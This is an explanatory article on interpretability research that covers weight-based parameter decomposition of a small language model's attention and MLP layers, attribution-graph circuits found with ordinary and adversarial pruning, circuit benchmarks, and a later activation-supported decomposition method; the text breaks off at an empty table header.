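Query 308 interacts most strongly with two keys, 218 and 485. They overlap, but each covers cases that the other handles less well.

| | Key 218 | Key 485 |
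|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | "it" | "there" |
| Also active on | – | "here" and "it" |
| When causally important | On any "it", and more so when it refers to nothing | When a copula verb follows |
| Main role with query 308 | Detects "it" before a copula verb | Detects "there is", "here are" and, less strongly, "it is" |

The pair with key 218 responds to both meanings of "it is", including "It is mine", where "it" refers to something, and "It is unusual". It is also too sensitive, since on some prompts a copula verb attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The pair therefore detects that "it" occurred somewhere before the verb, not that the two belong together grammatically.

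The two keys are associated with mostly the same values, whose labels mention pronouns, determiners and the dummy subjects "it" and "there". A value active on "there", "where" and "here" before forms of "to be" is associated only with key 485. One shared value, however, has a label about markers at the start of a document, which has no obvious connection to either construction. Either that label is wrong, or importance on the same tokens is a poor guide to which subcomponents work together.

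Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model distinguishes these constructions because different kinds of text tend to follow them. They suspect that a better model would have cleaner detectors. They leave open whether the problem is this model's size or the layer's early position, and what later layers do with the result.

### Do the heads move the same information?

When several heads attend to the previous token, they could all copy the same information, or each could copy a different part. To investigate this, the researchers compared the OV circuits of the heads. For each head, they calculated

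$$M^h_{\text{read}} = (W^h_{OV})^\top W^h_{OV}, \qquad M^h_{\text{write}} = W^h_{OV} (W^h_{OV})^\top.$$

The first matrix describes which directions the head reads from the residual stream and how strongly, and the second does the same for the directions it writes. The similarity between two such matrices is

$$S(M_a, M_b) = \frac{\langle M_a, M_b \rangle_F}{\lVert M_a \rVert_F\, \lVert M_b \rVert_F},$$

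where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It is 1 if two heads use the same directions in the same proportions and 0 if their directions are all perpendicular. For example, if one head reads the first and second coordinates equally and another reads the second and third, the similarity is 0.5.

The raw similarity can be misleading because a head may be able to read a direction in which the model's activations never vary. The researchers therefore rescaled each direction that a head can read according to how much the activations vary along it. For recent-token attention, they used tokens where key 329 is important, which is almost every token.

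Even unrelated heads have some similarity, because each head reads up to 128 of only 768 dimensions. For random matrices without rescaling, the expected value is approximately

$$\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{d_{\text{model}} + d_{\text{head}} + 1} = \frac{128}{897} \approx 0.143,$$

and a simulation with 1,000 random pairs gave the same result. No such formula exists for the rescaled version, so there the researchers relied on simulation alone.

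Bushnaq and colleagues left out head 4, which showed little sign of recent-token attention. Among the other five heads, the read directions were about as similar as random ones or slightly less so, and the write directions were about as similar as random ones or slightly more so. Head 1's read directions were about as similar to those of heads 0 and 2 as random ones would be, but much less similar to those of the others. They say this "weakly suggests" that the heads mostly move different information, perhaps because several heads together can read more of the residual stream than one can. On tokens where key 119 is important, the heads' read directions again weren't very similar, but their write directions were somewhat more similar than those of random matrices.

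A similarity slightly below the random level doesn't necessarily mean that heads avoid one another's directions. The random level depends on how evenly a matrix uses its 128 dimensions, and trained heads may use them less evenly than random matrices do. For example, two unrelated heads that each read 64 random directions with equal strength would have an expected similarity of only $64/768$, or about 0.083. A fairer baseline would keep each head's singular values and randomise only its directions.

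Different directions can also carry the same information, so two heads might read separate directions and still both identify the previous token. To test whether they are redundant, one could ablate one head's output and measure how much worse the model's predictions become, both with the other head intact and with it ablated.

Another analysis suggests more overlap. For each head, it lists the five value subcomponents that the head's OV circuit reads most strongly on tokens where key 119 is important. Two subcomponents are on all six lists. One is active on punctuation and symbols, and the other distinguishes function words such as "the" from words with more content. So the heads share some of the boundary information they read most strongly, although their read directions differ overall.

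### Does a computation really span several heads?

Goodfire's summary of the paper presents attention algorithms spread across heads as one of VPD's main discoveries, and says that no earlier method could find them automatically. The claim about earlier methods seems too strong, since He and colleagues had already reported Lorsa heads whose function came from several original heads. The evidence that algorithms are spread across heads varies by behaviour.

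| Behaviour | Size of the weights in each head | Interaction strengths | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens | Largest in head 1, substantial in others | Strong at short distances in several heads | Removing query 316 reduces attention in all the heads involved |
| Syntax boundaries | Query 316 as above | Depend on distance in almost every head | None reported for key 119 |
| "It is" and "there is" | Query 308 mostly in head 3, then head 5 | Strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5 | No visible effect on average attention |

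Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the weights alone are weak evidence. Most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head, but VPD does little to prevent this because its losses limit how many subcomponents the model needs, not how many heads each one reaches. A small weight in a head may also have no effect on what that head does.

Interaction strengths are better evidence because they show that both subcomponents in a pair interact in the same head. But the static strengths don't show whether the pair changes attention there, and the data-dependent ones don't show whether that change affects the output. Only the account of how the layer handles recent tokens is supported by both an ablation and a matching intervention on the pair. This is also the most general of the behaviours. The most specific one lies almost entirely in two heads.

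What it means for a computation to span heads is also debatable. Suppose two heads both use the direction $v$ in their queries, one to find the previous token and the other to find the last comma. Their query weights form a rank-one matrix, with $v$ as the read direction and the two heads' write directions joined end to end. Both parts are needed on the same tokens, so VPD's penalties favour one subcomponent over two. The result would look like one mechanism that spans two heads, although the heads share only an input. Each head has its own softmax, so one head's attention pattern doesn't affect the other's within the same layer.

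Query 316 partly fits this description, because it helps some heads attend to the previous token and helps head 4 attend to distant punctuation. The case for a shared computation is stronger for recent tokens, since several heads respond to the pair in a similar way. But the ablation removed query 316 from all heads at once, so it can't show whether the model needs them together. Ablating the subcomponent's slice in one head at a time would test this more directly.

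The two near-constant subcomponents, query 316 and key 329, take part in only 62 of the 720 pairs, but Bushnaq and colleagues say that the vast majority of attention scores seem to involve at least one of them. The other 658 pairs include the most selective behaviour, and the researchers examined only two of them closely. They studied one layer of one small model in detail, and that layer had the fewest live subcomponents. Different runs of VPD produce quite different subcomponents on average, so it would be useful to know whether other runs find counterparts of query 316 and key 119.

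### What other units would have shown

Bushnaq and colleagues didn't apply other methods to this attention layer, so any comparison is partly a guess. An analysis of whole heads would certainly have shown that head 1 attends to the previous token, and probably that head 4 attends to distant punctuation, which is visible in its attention patterns. But it would not have shown that both behaviors depend on query 316. Researchers could also easily have labeled head 1 a previous-token head and overlooked the roughly 40% of its attention that goes elsewhere, some of it because of key 119.

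Sparse features might have hidden the preference for recent tokens in a different way. Query 316 and key 329 read something present on almost every token, so an SAE could put much of it in its constant term. QK attribution would then show the largest influence on attention to recent tokens as a product of two constants, with no feature to interpret. This wouldn't always happen, since Wynroe and Sharkey found a query feature in GPT-2 small that was active on a large share of tokens.

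For syntax boundaries, features might be more informative than the key subcomponents. Key 119 groups commas, brackets, line breaks and "the" together. A feature dictionary would probably have separate features for them, so QK attribution could show which one attracted attention on a particular prompt. But it would list them as separate feature pairs, and a researcher would have to notice that they all act through the same piece of the key matrix.

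## Circuits across layers and the test that small circuits fail

The query and key pairs in layer 1 help explain where that layer attends, but a prediction usually depends on several layers in series. To follow a computation from input to output, Bushnaq and colleagues linked subcomponents from all four layers into attribution graphs, then looked for the smallest graph that could account for a single prediction. The result depended heavily on how they treated the subcomponents they left out.

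### Linking subcomponents into a graph

Each node in these graphs is one subcomponent at one token position. Each edge estimates how much a source subcomponent $c'$ directly contributes to the reading of a target subcomponent $c$:

$$\mathrm{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

Here $a$ is a subcomponent's reading and $g$ is its causal importance. The derivative measures how sensitive the target's reading is to the source's. The star means the calculation blocks gradients at every subcomponent other than the source, so only direct influence counts. Multiplying by the source's reading turns the sensitivity into a contribution, and multiplying by its causal importance excludes sources the model doesn't need.

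For example, suppose a source has a reading of 2 and adds 0.5 per unit directly to the target. It also adds 1 per unit to a third subcomponent, which in turn adds 3 per unit to the target. The ordinary derivative is 3.5, which would give a contribution of 7. With the third subcomponent blocked, the derivative is 0.5 and the contribution is 1. The other 6 belongs to the edge from the third subcomponent to the target.

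A direct edge can skip layers through the residual stream. Most edges stay at one token position, except inside attention layers, where edges run from keys and values at earlier tokens to output subcomponents at later ones.

### Pruning for one prediction

The average token uses about 205 subcomponents, so a prompt of a few words can produce a graph with hundreds of nodes. Many of those nodes matter only for other predictions, so Bushnaq and colleagues learned new causal importances for one prompt and one predicted token. They kept the subcomponents fixed and started from the importances predicted by VPD's importance network. They minimised a reconstruction loss, the chosen token's negative log probability, along with a penalty on importance. Subcomponents whose importance reached 0 dropped out of the graph.

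They did this in two ways. In ordinary pruning, the masks equal the importances, so the model runs without the dropped subcomponents. In adversarial pruning, the dropped subcomponents get random masks in one loss and worst-case masks in another, and the prediction has to hold under both.

Because the researchers used a single prompt, they couldn't share masks across many texts to stop the adversary from exploiting noise. Instead, they let the adversary control only subcomponents that already had some causal importance on that prompt, and gave the rest random masks.

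### Why the model writes "her"

After "The princess lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Adversarial pruning left 150 nodes, and the two largest positive contributions to "her" came from separate paths.

The path that carries gender starts with MLP subcomponents in layer 0 at "princess". One of these responds to female names and other text about women, but also to unrelated, often scientific, text. They feed a value subcomponent in layer 3, and an output subcomponent in the same layer writes the result at "lost". The query and key subcomponents on this path are active almost everywhere, so the information seems to travel through general attention to the previous token rather than attention specific to people. Removing the output subcomponent from the target model changed its top prediction to "his".

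The other path starts at "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Verb-related subcomponents in layer 0 feed two MLP subcomponents in layer 2. The first distinguishes verbs by context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is strongly active on the first "like" but weakly active on the second, where its causal importance is 0.

Ordinary pruning left only six nodes, which almost exactly match the strongest ones in these two paths. The table gives the probability of "her" for each graph.

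| Graph | Nodes | Everything else removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pruning | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Pruning with random masks | 14 | Not given | Not given | Below 0.0005 |
| Adversarial pruning | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-node graph does very well by the usual standards, but an adversary that controls the missing subcomponents can almost eliminate its prediction of "her". Without the adversary, the graph predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does, and still predicts it under random masks. For "The lady lost", it again gives "her" a probability of 0.895, although random masks reduce this to 0.275. Pruning with random masks produced a graph that failed against the adversary in the same way.

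The six nodes include no query or key subcomponents, so each head divides its attention equally among "The", "princess" and "lost". The third that goes to "princess" is apparently enough to supply the gender information. The six-node graph therefore gets this information from the right word without the mechanism that the target model uses to attend to it. On a longer prompt, equal attention would give "princess" a smaller share.

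The same analysis of "The prince lost" gave similar results. The target model gives "his" a probability of 0.512, and adversarial pruning left 160 nodes. Of the 150 nodes in the princess graph, 95 reappeared at the same positions, including those on the path from the verb but not those on the path that carries femaleness. Ordinary pruning again left six nodes, which again failed under adversarial masks. The nodes that carry information from "prince" were active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones.

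Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that "his" is the default unless something contradicts it. To support this, they ran the princess prompt with only the six nodes from the prince graph, and the model predicted "his". This is weak evidence, because pruning had selected those nodes for predicting "his" and would not have favored any that detect women. The ablation in the target model, where removing one subcomponent changed "her" to "his", is more convincing.

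### How a circuit can outperform its model

Six subcomponents predict "her" better than the whole model does. An invented model with three pieces and only two possible words, "her" and "his", shows how this can happen. Pieces A and B each add 3 to the logit for "her", and piece C adds 4 to the logit for "his".

| Pieces | Logit for "her" | Logit for "his" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
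| All three | 6 | 4 | 0.88 |
| A alone | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A, with B and C at half strength | 4.5 | 2 | 0.92 |
| A and C | 3 | 4 | 0.27 |
| A and B | 6 | 0 | 0.998 |

Piece A alone outperforms the full model because removing everything else also removes C, which works against A. Random masks tend to weaken B and C together, so A usually passes the random-mask test too. A fails when the adversary removes B and keeps C, which shows that the full model needs B to overcome C. A circuit of A and B passes because it gives 0.88 even with C at full strength.

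Bushnaq and colleagues explain the six-node graph's failure similarly, saying that it doesn't suppress other paths that would predict different words. They also see ordinary graphs outperforming the target model as further evidence that these graphs are unfaithful. But the 150-node graph outperforms it too, giving "her" a probability of 1.000 compared with the model's 0.586. The likely cause is the loss, which rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model's probability. In the invented model, C affects the true probability but never needs to be in the circuit. The 150-node graph may therefore leave out much of why the target model isn't more certain. The researchers describe an alternative loss that compares the full output distributions, which would be better for explaining that uncertainty.

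### Closing an angle bracket

The second case study uses attention in several layers. Given "< u , v", the target model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Adversarial pruning left 158 nodes, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets or similar symbols. The researchers then removed some of the graph's subcomponents from the target model. The attention ablations in this table affect output subcomponents at "v".

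| Removed from the target model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| One MLP subcomponent in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| One MLP subcomponent in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| Both of these MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |
| Layer 1 attention outputs | 0.015 |
| Layer 2 attention outputs | 0.02 |
| Layer 3 attention outputs, except one | 0.498 |

**Layer 1** moves information from "<" to "v" using familiar subcomponents. The graph's only query subcomponent at "v" is query 316, which is important on almost every token. At "<", the graph contains key 329, the usual partner of query 316 for recent tokens, and key 119, which marks syntax boundaries. At the comma, it contains only key 329. Eight value subcomponents at "<" carry information about the token. Three respond mainly to angle brackets, while others respond to opening brackets or delimiters in general. Five output subcomponents write the result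 at "v". One is active mostly where an angle bracket is still open, and another is active on markup and code in general.

**Layer 2** attends to the bracket more selectively. Two query subcomponents at "v" interact with four key subcomponents at "<", at least two of which respond to opening brackets and other opening delimiters. One of the query subcomponents receives a large contribution from the layer 1 output for markup and code, and a small one from the output for open angle brackets. Layer 2 therefore seems to attend to an opening delimiter partly because of what layer 1 moved to "v", which is an example of query composition.

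Removing the layer 2 outputs raised the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer distinguished between the kinds. This is good evidence that layer 2 moves information about the bracket's type. The evidence for query composition is weaker because it comes only from attributions. Also, the larger contribution comes from a subcomponent for markup in general, so the query may depend more on the type of text than on the open bracket. Removing the two layer 1 outputs and measuring how much layer 2 still attends from "v" to "<" would test query composition directly.

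**Layer 3** contributes little beyond general attention to recent tokens. The table shows one exception, an output subcomponent whose removal destroys the prediction. The researchers think it acts as a bias that keeps later activations at their usual size, rather than as part of the bracket computation.

The comma doesn't seem to trigger any of this. The model also ranks ">" first directly after "u", though with a probability of only 0.119, and the graph for that prediction has a similar structure. The model doesn't predict ">" after the comma.

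Ordinary pruning reduced the bracket graph to 14 nodes, and this smaller graph again failed completely under adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues trace a path through it from "<" through layer 2 attention to the MLPs in layers 2 and 3. The path bypasses layer 1 attention, although removing the layer 1 outputs from the target model nearly eliminates ">".

This graph also allows a fairer size comparison. For the princess prompt, the penalty on importance was about 11 times larger in ordinary pruning than in adversarial pruning, so the difference between 6 and 150 nodes isn't due only to the adversary. For the bracket, ordinary pruning with a penalty weight of 0.1 left 14 nodes after "v", while adversarial pruning with the same weight left 162 after "u". These counts are for different predictions, but most of the gap in size seems to come from the adversary.

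### What this implies for earlier circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem probably affects any method that selects parts of a network without an adversary, which would include much of the published work on circuits. The best evidence comes from the layer 1 outputs in the bracket graph. Removing them from the 158-node graph left the probability of ">" at about 1.000 when everything outside the graph was also absent, so with ordinary masking the researchers would have concluded that these outputs don't matter. With adversarial masks outside the graph, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 they got by removing the same outputs from the target model.

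Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also detect this without an adversary. After the same removal, the circuit would score about 1.000 and the model 0.015, a gap of 0.985. Their search for heads that widened this gap was effectively an adversary too, and it found a large gap in the indirect-object circuit. So the criticism applies to at least one well-known circuit, but Wang and colleagues had already reported that weakness.

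It is less certain how far this applies to other circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues pruned graphs for a few prompts in one small model, and each search could adjust hundreds of importances to fit one prediction. Earlier researchers usually selected parts using many prompts, which makes a coincidental solution less likely. Many also replaced missing parts with activations from other prompts, so the rest of the model still received plausible inputs. It would be useful to run an adversarial search on published circuits with the kind of ablation used to find them.

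An ordinary graph does establish sufficiency. Six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" on this prompt when nothing else interferes, and they identify the main paths in the larger graph. That may be all someone needs to find where gender information enters the prediction. But the graph doesn't show that the other subcomponents are unnecessary in the full model, so it can't support a claim that the circuit is complete.

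The 150-node graph is also incomplete. Under adversarial masks, it gives "her" a probability of 0.443, compared with 0.586 in the target model. The search for those masks ran for only four steps, as it did during pruning. Bushnaq and colleagues write that all 150 nodes probably play some role, since pruning would otherwise have removed them. But pruning could keep a node because it helps against unusual combinations of masks, even if it contributes little in normal use. The count also depends on the penalty and the strength of the adversary, so 150 isn't the number of parts the model uses for this prediction.

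### One behaviour, several valid circuits

More than one circuit may pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different parts of this network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and there were several consistent ways to interpret a single part's neurons as logic gates.

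Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. An algorithm could, for instance, compute "either input" and "both inputs" and then combine them, or detect each of the two cases in which only one input is 1. For each algorithm, they found neurons that passed every intervention perfectly, and they found them in more than one place. Researchers who had tested only one algorithm could easily have concluded that it was the right one.

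Their circuit test removes everything outside the circuit at once, much like ordinary pruning. Adversarial masks would probably reject some of the alternatives, but they can't guarantee a unique answer, since either of two redundant routes would still pass. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could instead accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps people change it, though such an explanation might not provide a sense of understanding.

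*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem seems to persist beyond toy networks, in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It leaves open whether circuits made of learned features have the same problem. The low similarity between VPD runs is a reason to expect that circuits made of weight subcomponents do.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines whether networks with the same behaviour use the same mechanism. It studies 30 recurrent networks that learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units in each network that carried this information, requiring a success rate above 90% when they replaced the units' activations with those from another input. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.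 The researchers tested every set of units, as well as all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small. An exhaustive search would be impossible for the 150-node graph, which has about $10^{45}$ subsets even without partial ablations.

How researchers remove a part can also change the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a case in which zero ablation and replacement with activations from other inputs give completely different results for the same neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that ablating weights doesn't require choosing a replacement activation. But removing a subcomponent is still a form of zero ablation. For example, removing the bias-like output in layer 3 ruins the prediction, but replacing it with its average might do much less damage.

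### What circuit benchmarks measure

If several circuits can explain one behaviour, researchers need a fair way to compare the methods that find them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark with fixed tasks, models and replacement prompts. They score a circuit $C$ of a model $N$ by

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the replacement prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model.

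Because a method's results depend on how large a circuit it may use, Mueller and colleagues combine the scores over all sizes $k$, from almost nothing to the whole model:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, where higher is better, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far its behaviour is from the model's, where 0 is best. A circuit that scores 1.5 at every size would have a CPR of 1.5, better than the 1 for a perfect match, but a CMD of 0.5. The princess graphs predict "her" more confidently than the target model, which would tend to raise their CPR but would worsen their CMD.

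CMD also has a drawback, according to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). A method that correctly finds parts with a strong negative effect will include them in small circuits, which lowers $f$ and makes the method look worse. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, still uses both measures.

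The benchmark also includes a model trained to implement a known circuit for the indirect-object task. The last column of this table shows how well each method separated that circuit's connections from the model's other connections, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The middle columns give CMD on the same task in two ordinary models.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Recovery of known circuit |
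|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Gradients averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Exact patching has the best score on GPT-2 small but does worse than chance at recovering the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and they note that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together. Adversarial masks address the same weakness, but the benchmark doesn't use them. It replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the other prompt, so a circuit could score well and still fail a worst-case test.

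*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that faithfulness scores can mislead. It compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same search method. The circuit rated more faithful by KL divergence behaved worse on new data in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Selecting by faithfulness therefore picked the better circuit most of the time, but it also rejected some better circuits that the search had already found.

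### How much robustness to demand

The whole decomposition passes short adversarial tests but fails long ones. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for one set of masks to use across 128 texts and measured the KL divergence from the target model. The last column converts the divergence to the typical factor by which the masks lower the probabilities of tokens the target model predicts.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence | Typical reduction in probability |
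|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
| 40 | 1.35 | 3.9 times |
| 80 | 3.84 | 46 times |
| 160 | 25.3 | 93 billion times |
| 320 | 40.2 | $3 \times 10^{17}$ times |

After 20 steps of the search, the masked model still generates partly coherent text. By 160 steps, the search has found masks that destroy the model's predictions while changing only subcomponents that VPD classifies as unimportant. This clearly violates the requirement that the output survive every combination of masks.

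However, meeting it completely might not be desirable, because an unrestricted adversary can exploit the slight interference from idle circuits. Suppose a model contains 10,000 idle circuits, each of which randomly adds either 0.001 or −0.001 to an output. Their sum is typically about $0.001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$, which is small enough to ignore. But an adversary that keeps only the positive contributions gets about $5{,}000 \times 0.001 = 5$.

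The problem gets worse in larger models. If the typical total stays at 0.1 while the number of idle circuits $n$ grows, each circuit contributes $0.1/\sqrt{n}$, and the worst case is $0.05\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.5 for 100 circuits, 5 for 10,000, and 50 for a million.

Sharing the masks across texts removes most of this effect. If the signs vary independently across 128 texts, an adversary using one set of masks to push all the outputs upward can raise them by only about 0.35 on average, instead of 5. The results in the table come from shared masks, so this kind of simple noise is unlikely to explain a divergence of 40. Noise may still play a part, because a real model has several layers that could amplify small errors, but the decomposition seems to have systematic flaws as well. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that much better robustness is possible.

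Some of the failures may come from dividing mechanisms too finely. For example, two subcomponents of the same component might cancel each other when the component is idle, and an adversary can break the cancellation by removing only one. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so its test masks them separately and is stricter than a test that gives each component a single mask. How much this matters in practice is unknown.

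The proposed standard is that a decomposition should survive the ablations people are likely to perform, on the inputs they care about. This is reasonable for a planned edit, which can be tested directly, but harder to apply to an explanation that other people might later use in ways its discoverers didn't expect. Anyone claiming robustness should at least report the number of adversarial steps and whether the texts shared masks, because the same decomposition can score 0.83 or 40.2 depending on these choices.

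### Combining explanations

One likely use is to combine explanations of different prompts. If the sets of components $S_1$ and $S_2$ explain the outputs on texts $x_1$ and $x_2$, their union should still work on both:

$$f\Bigl(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Bigr) \approx f\Bigl(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} \theta_i\Bigr),$$

and likewise for $x_2$. Here $\theta_i$ is the parameter vector of component $i$.

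In the model with pieces A, B and C, suppose that A alone explains the princess prompt and C alone explains a prompt about a prince. Each gives the right answer on its own, but together they give "her" a probability of only 0.27 on the princess prompt. If the explanation for the princess prompt contains both A and B, adding C leaves the probability of "her" at 0.88. The adversary's test already covers this combination because the adversary could switch C on.

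Without such a test, a decomposition could even consist of a separate made-up component for every training text. Each explanation would look perfect by itself but would not apply to new text.

In principle, researchers could combine explanations of single prompts into an account of bracket closing, then into accounts of broader behaviours. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure their decomposition is robust enough for this, because they don't know how much robustness combining explanations requires. They suggest directing the adversary towards sets of subcomponents that are important on other texts in the same batch. The test would then use combinations more like the ones researchers need. A simple first check would be to combine the princess and prince graphs and see whether the model still predicts the right pronoun on each prompt.

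### Why an attribution graph isn't an algorithm

Even a perfectly robust graph would not show how its nodes compute their readings. It shows how strongly one node influenced another on one prompt, which is not enough to calculate the model's output. The edges are also local estimates, so, like the gradients in attribution-based parameter decomposition, they can greatly underestimate a subcomponent's effect when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token.

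MLP neurons cause a different problem. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$, where two subcomponents supply $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. The output is 0.5, and removing either subcomponent reduces it to 0. The gradient is 1 for each input, so the graph shows two contributions of 1. A reader can't tell from these contributions that the neuron needs both inputs, or that its output is 0.5 rather than 2.

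If thousands of subcomponents interacted like this, describing the computation might be hopeless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that training should discourage interactions between unrelated circuits, because they would tend to cause errors. They also roughly measured how strongly pairs of subcomponents in each MLP's input matrix interact. A pair scores highly if both subcomponents connect strongly to the same neurons, and if both are important and have large readings on the same tokens. They scaled the scores so that each subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1.

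In layer 0, most scores between different subcomponents were far below 1. Many of the high scores were between subcomponents that VPD's clustering had already grouped together, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The researchers call the measure crude, and it doesn't show whether an interaction affects the output. The MLP in layer 1, the layer whose attention they analysed in most detail, had particularly many interactions, which they take as a possible sign that the decomposition of that layer is "somewhat pathological".

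They made no equivalent measurement for attention. The pairs of query and key subcomponents give a nearly complete formula for each attention score, which is more than an attribution graph provides. But the softmax then normalizes the scores against each other, and the values that a head moves depend on the result. A full description of the bracket-closing algorithm would have to include how layer 1's output changes the scores in layer 2, and which tokens receive the most attention as a result. The bracket graph identifies the subcomponents this description would need to cover.

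## Weight components tied to activation features in larger models, late 2026

The graphs for "her" and for the angle bracket come from a model with 67 million parameters. When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, they called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Two other groups then got poor results when they ran VPD on single matrices of larger models, and each proposed an alternative.

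*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) introduces activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which pairs every piece of a weight matrix with a feature like those a sparse autoencoder learns. The pieces, called weight components, are rank-one matrices like VPD's subcomponents, but training doesn't require them to add up to the original matrix.

### One feature for each weight component

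A matrix can be split in countless ways, and the weights alone don't show which split the model uses. Cao and colleagues argue that activations supply the missing constraint, because they show what information is present when a component is in use and what the component produces. VPD also uses more than the weights, since it tests its subcomponents on real text, but it evaluates them by the model's final output, while ASPD uses the activations around the matrix.

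Ideally, they would switch off each component in turn, record how much every feature changes, and train the components so that each affects only a few features. With 36,864 components and as many features, that means about 1.36 billion pairs at every training step. ASPD takes a shortcut and builds the pairing in:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream $r_t$ at token $t$ and computes the activations of $C$ features. It keeps only the largest, an average of 32 per token.
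2. A decoder reconstructs $r_t$ from those features, as in an SAE.
3. Feature $c$ also acts as the switch for weight component $c$. The switch $g_{t,c}$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise.
4. The components that are on try to reproduce the output of the matrix, $y_t = W x_t$:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{c=1}^{C} g_{t,c}\,(v_c \cdot x_t)\,u_c$$

Training minimises the error in $\hat{y}_t$ plus the error in the reconstructed residual stream. Both errors are local, so, unlike in VPD, the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers. This is probably the main reason ASPD is easier to train in deep models.

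Unlike causal importance, the switch indicates that a feature is present, not that the component is necessary. Like the original SPD, ASPD processes one token position at a time, so it can't detect when a query component is unnecessary because no key matches it.

For attention output matrices, the encoder reads the residual stream after the layer has added its output, because the earlier stream lacks the information that the heads move from other positions. Which components are switched on can therefore depend on the output they are supposed to explain. Choosing 32 of 36,864 components can convey up to about 370 bits, and ASPD has no random or adversarial masks to prevent the encoder from passing information about the output through this choice.

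### A transcoder as a special case

Cao and colleagues also claim that a transcoder is a form of parameter decomposition. To get one from ASPD, drop the loss for reconstructing the residual stream, let the encoder read the matrix's own input $x_t$, and use the same direction $v_c$ for the switch and the reading. A component is then on exactly when its reading is positive, so without biases

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_c \mathrm{ReLU}(v_c \cdot x_t)\,u_c,$$

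which is the usual formula for a transcoder. The algebra is correct, but it applies to a transcoder trained on a single matrix. Most transcoders replace a whole MLP, including its nonlinear function, so their features have no single matrix to be pieces of.

Even for one matrix, the result can fail the requirements that Braun and colleagues set for a parameter decomposition. For a single weight of 1, a transcoder can learn one feature with $v = u = 1$ for positive inputs and one with $v = u = -1$ for negative inputs. Each feature contributes $uv = 1$, so they sum to 2 instead of the original weight. Braun and colleagues' partial-ablation requirement also rules out this kind of split. The transcoder accurately describes what the matrix does on each input, but it doesn't divide the matrix into parts. The same can happen in ASPD.

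### Results on one matrix at a time

Cao and colleagues tested four methods on one matrix in each of three models: the first MLP matrix of layer 0 in GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix of layer 13 in Gemma-2-2B, and the attention output matrix of layer 17 in Qwen-3-8B. They compared ASPD, the single-matrix transcoder, VPD, and VPD with ASPD's local output loss added. They trained each method on 2 billion tokens with a target average of 32 active components, out of 24,576 for GPT-2 small and 36,864 for the other two models.

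They used three measures of meaning. The first is the intruder test from the VPD paper, here with the odd text taken from another component. Chance is again 0.20. The second is overlap, the average share of token types that two components have in common, and lower is better. The third is a matching score. They used a separately trained SAE to find the output feature that each component affects most, and a language model rated how similar the component and the feature are in meaning, from 1 to 3. The score is how far this rating exceeds the rating for random pairs. All intervals below are 95% confidence intervals.

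| Measure and model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD with local loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
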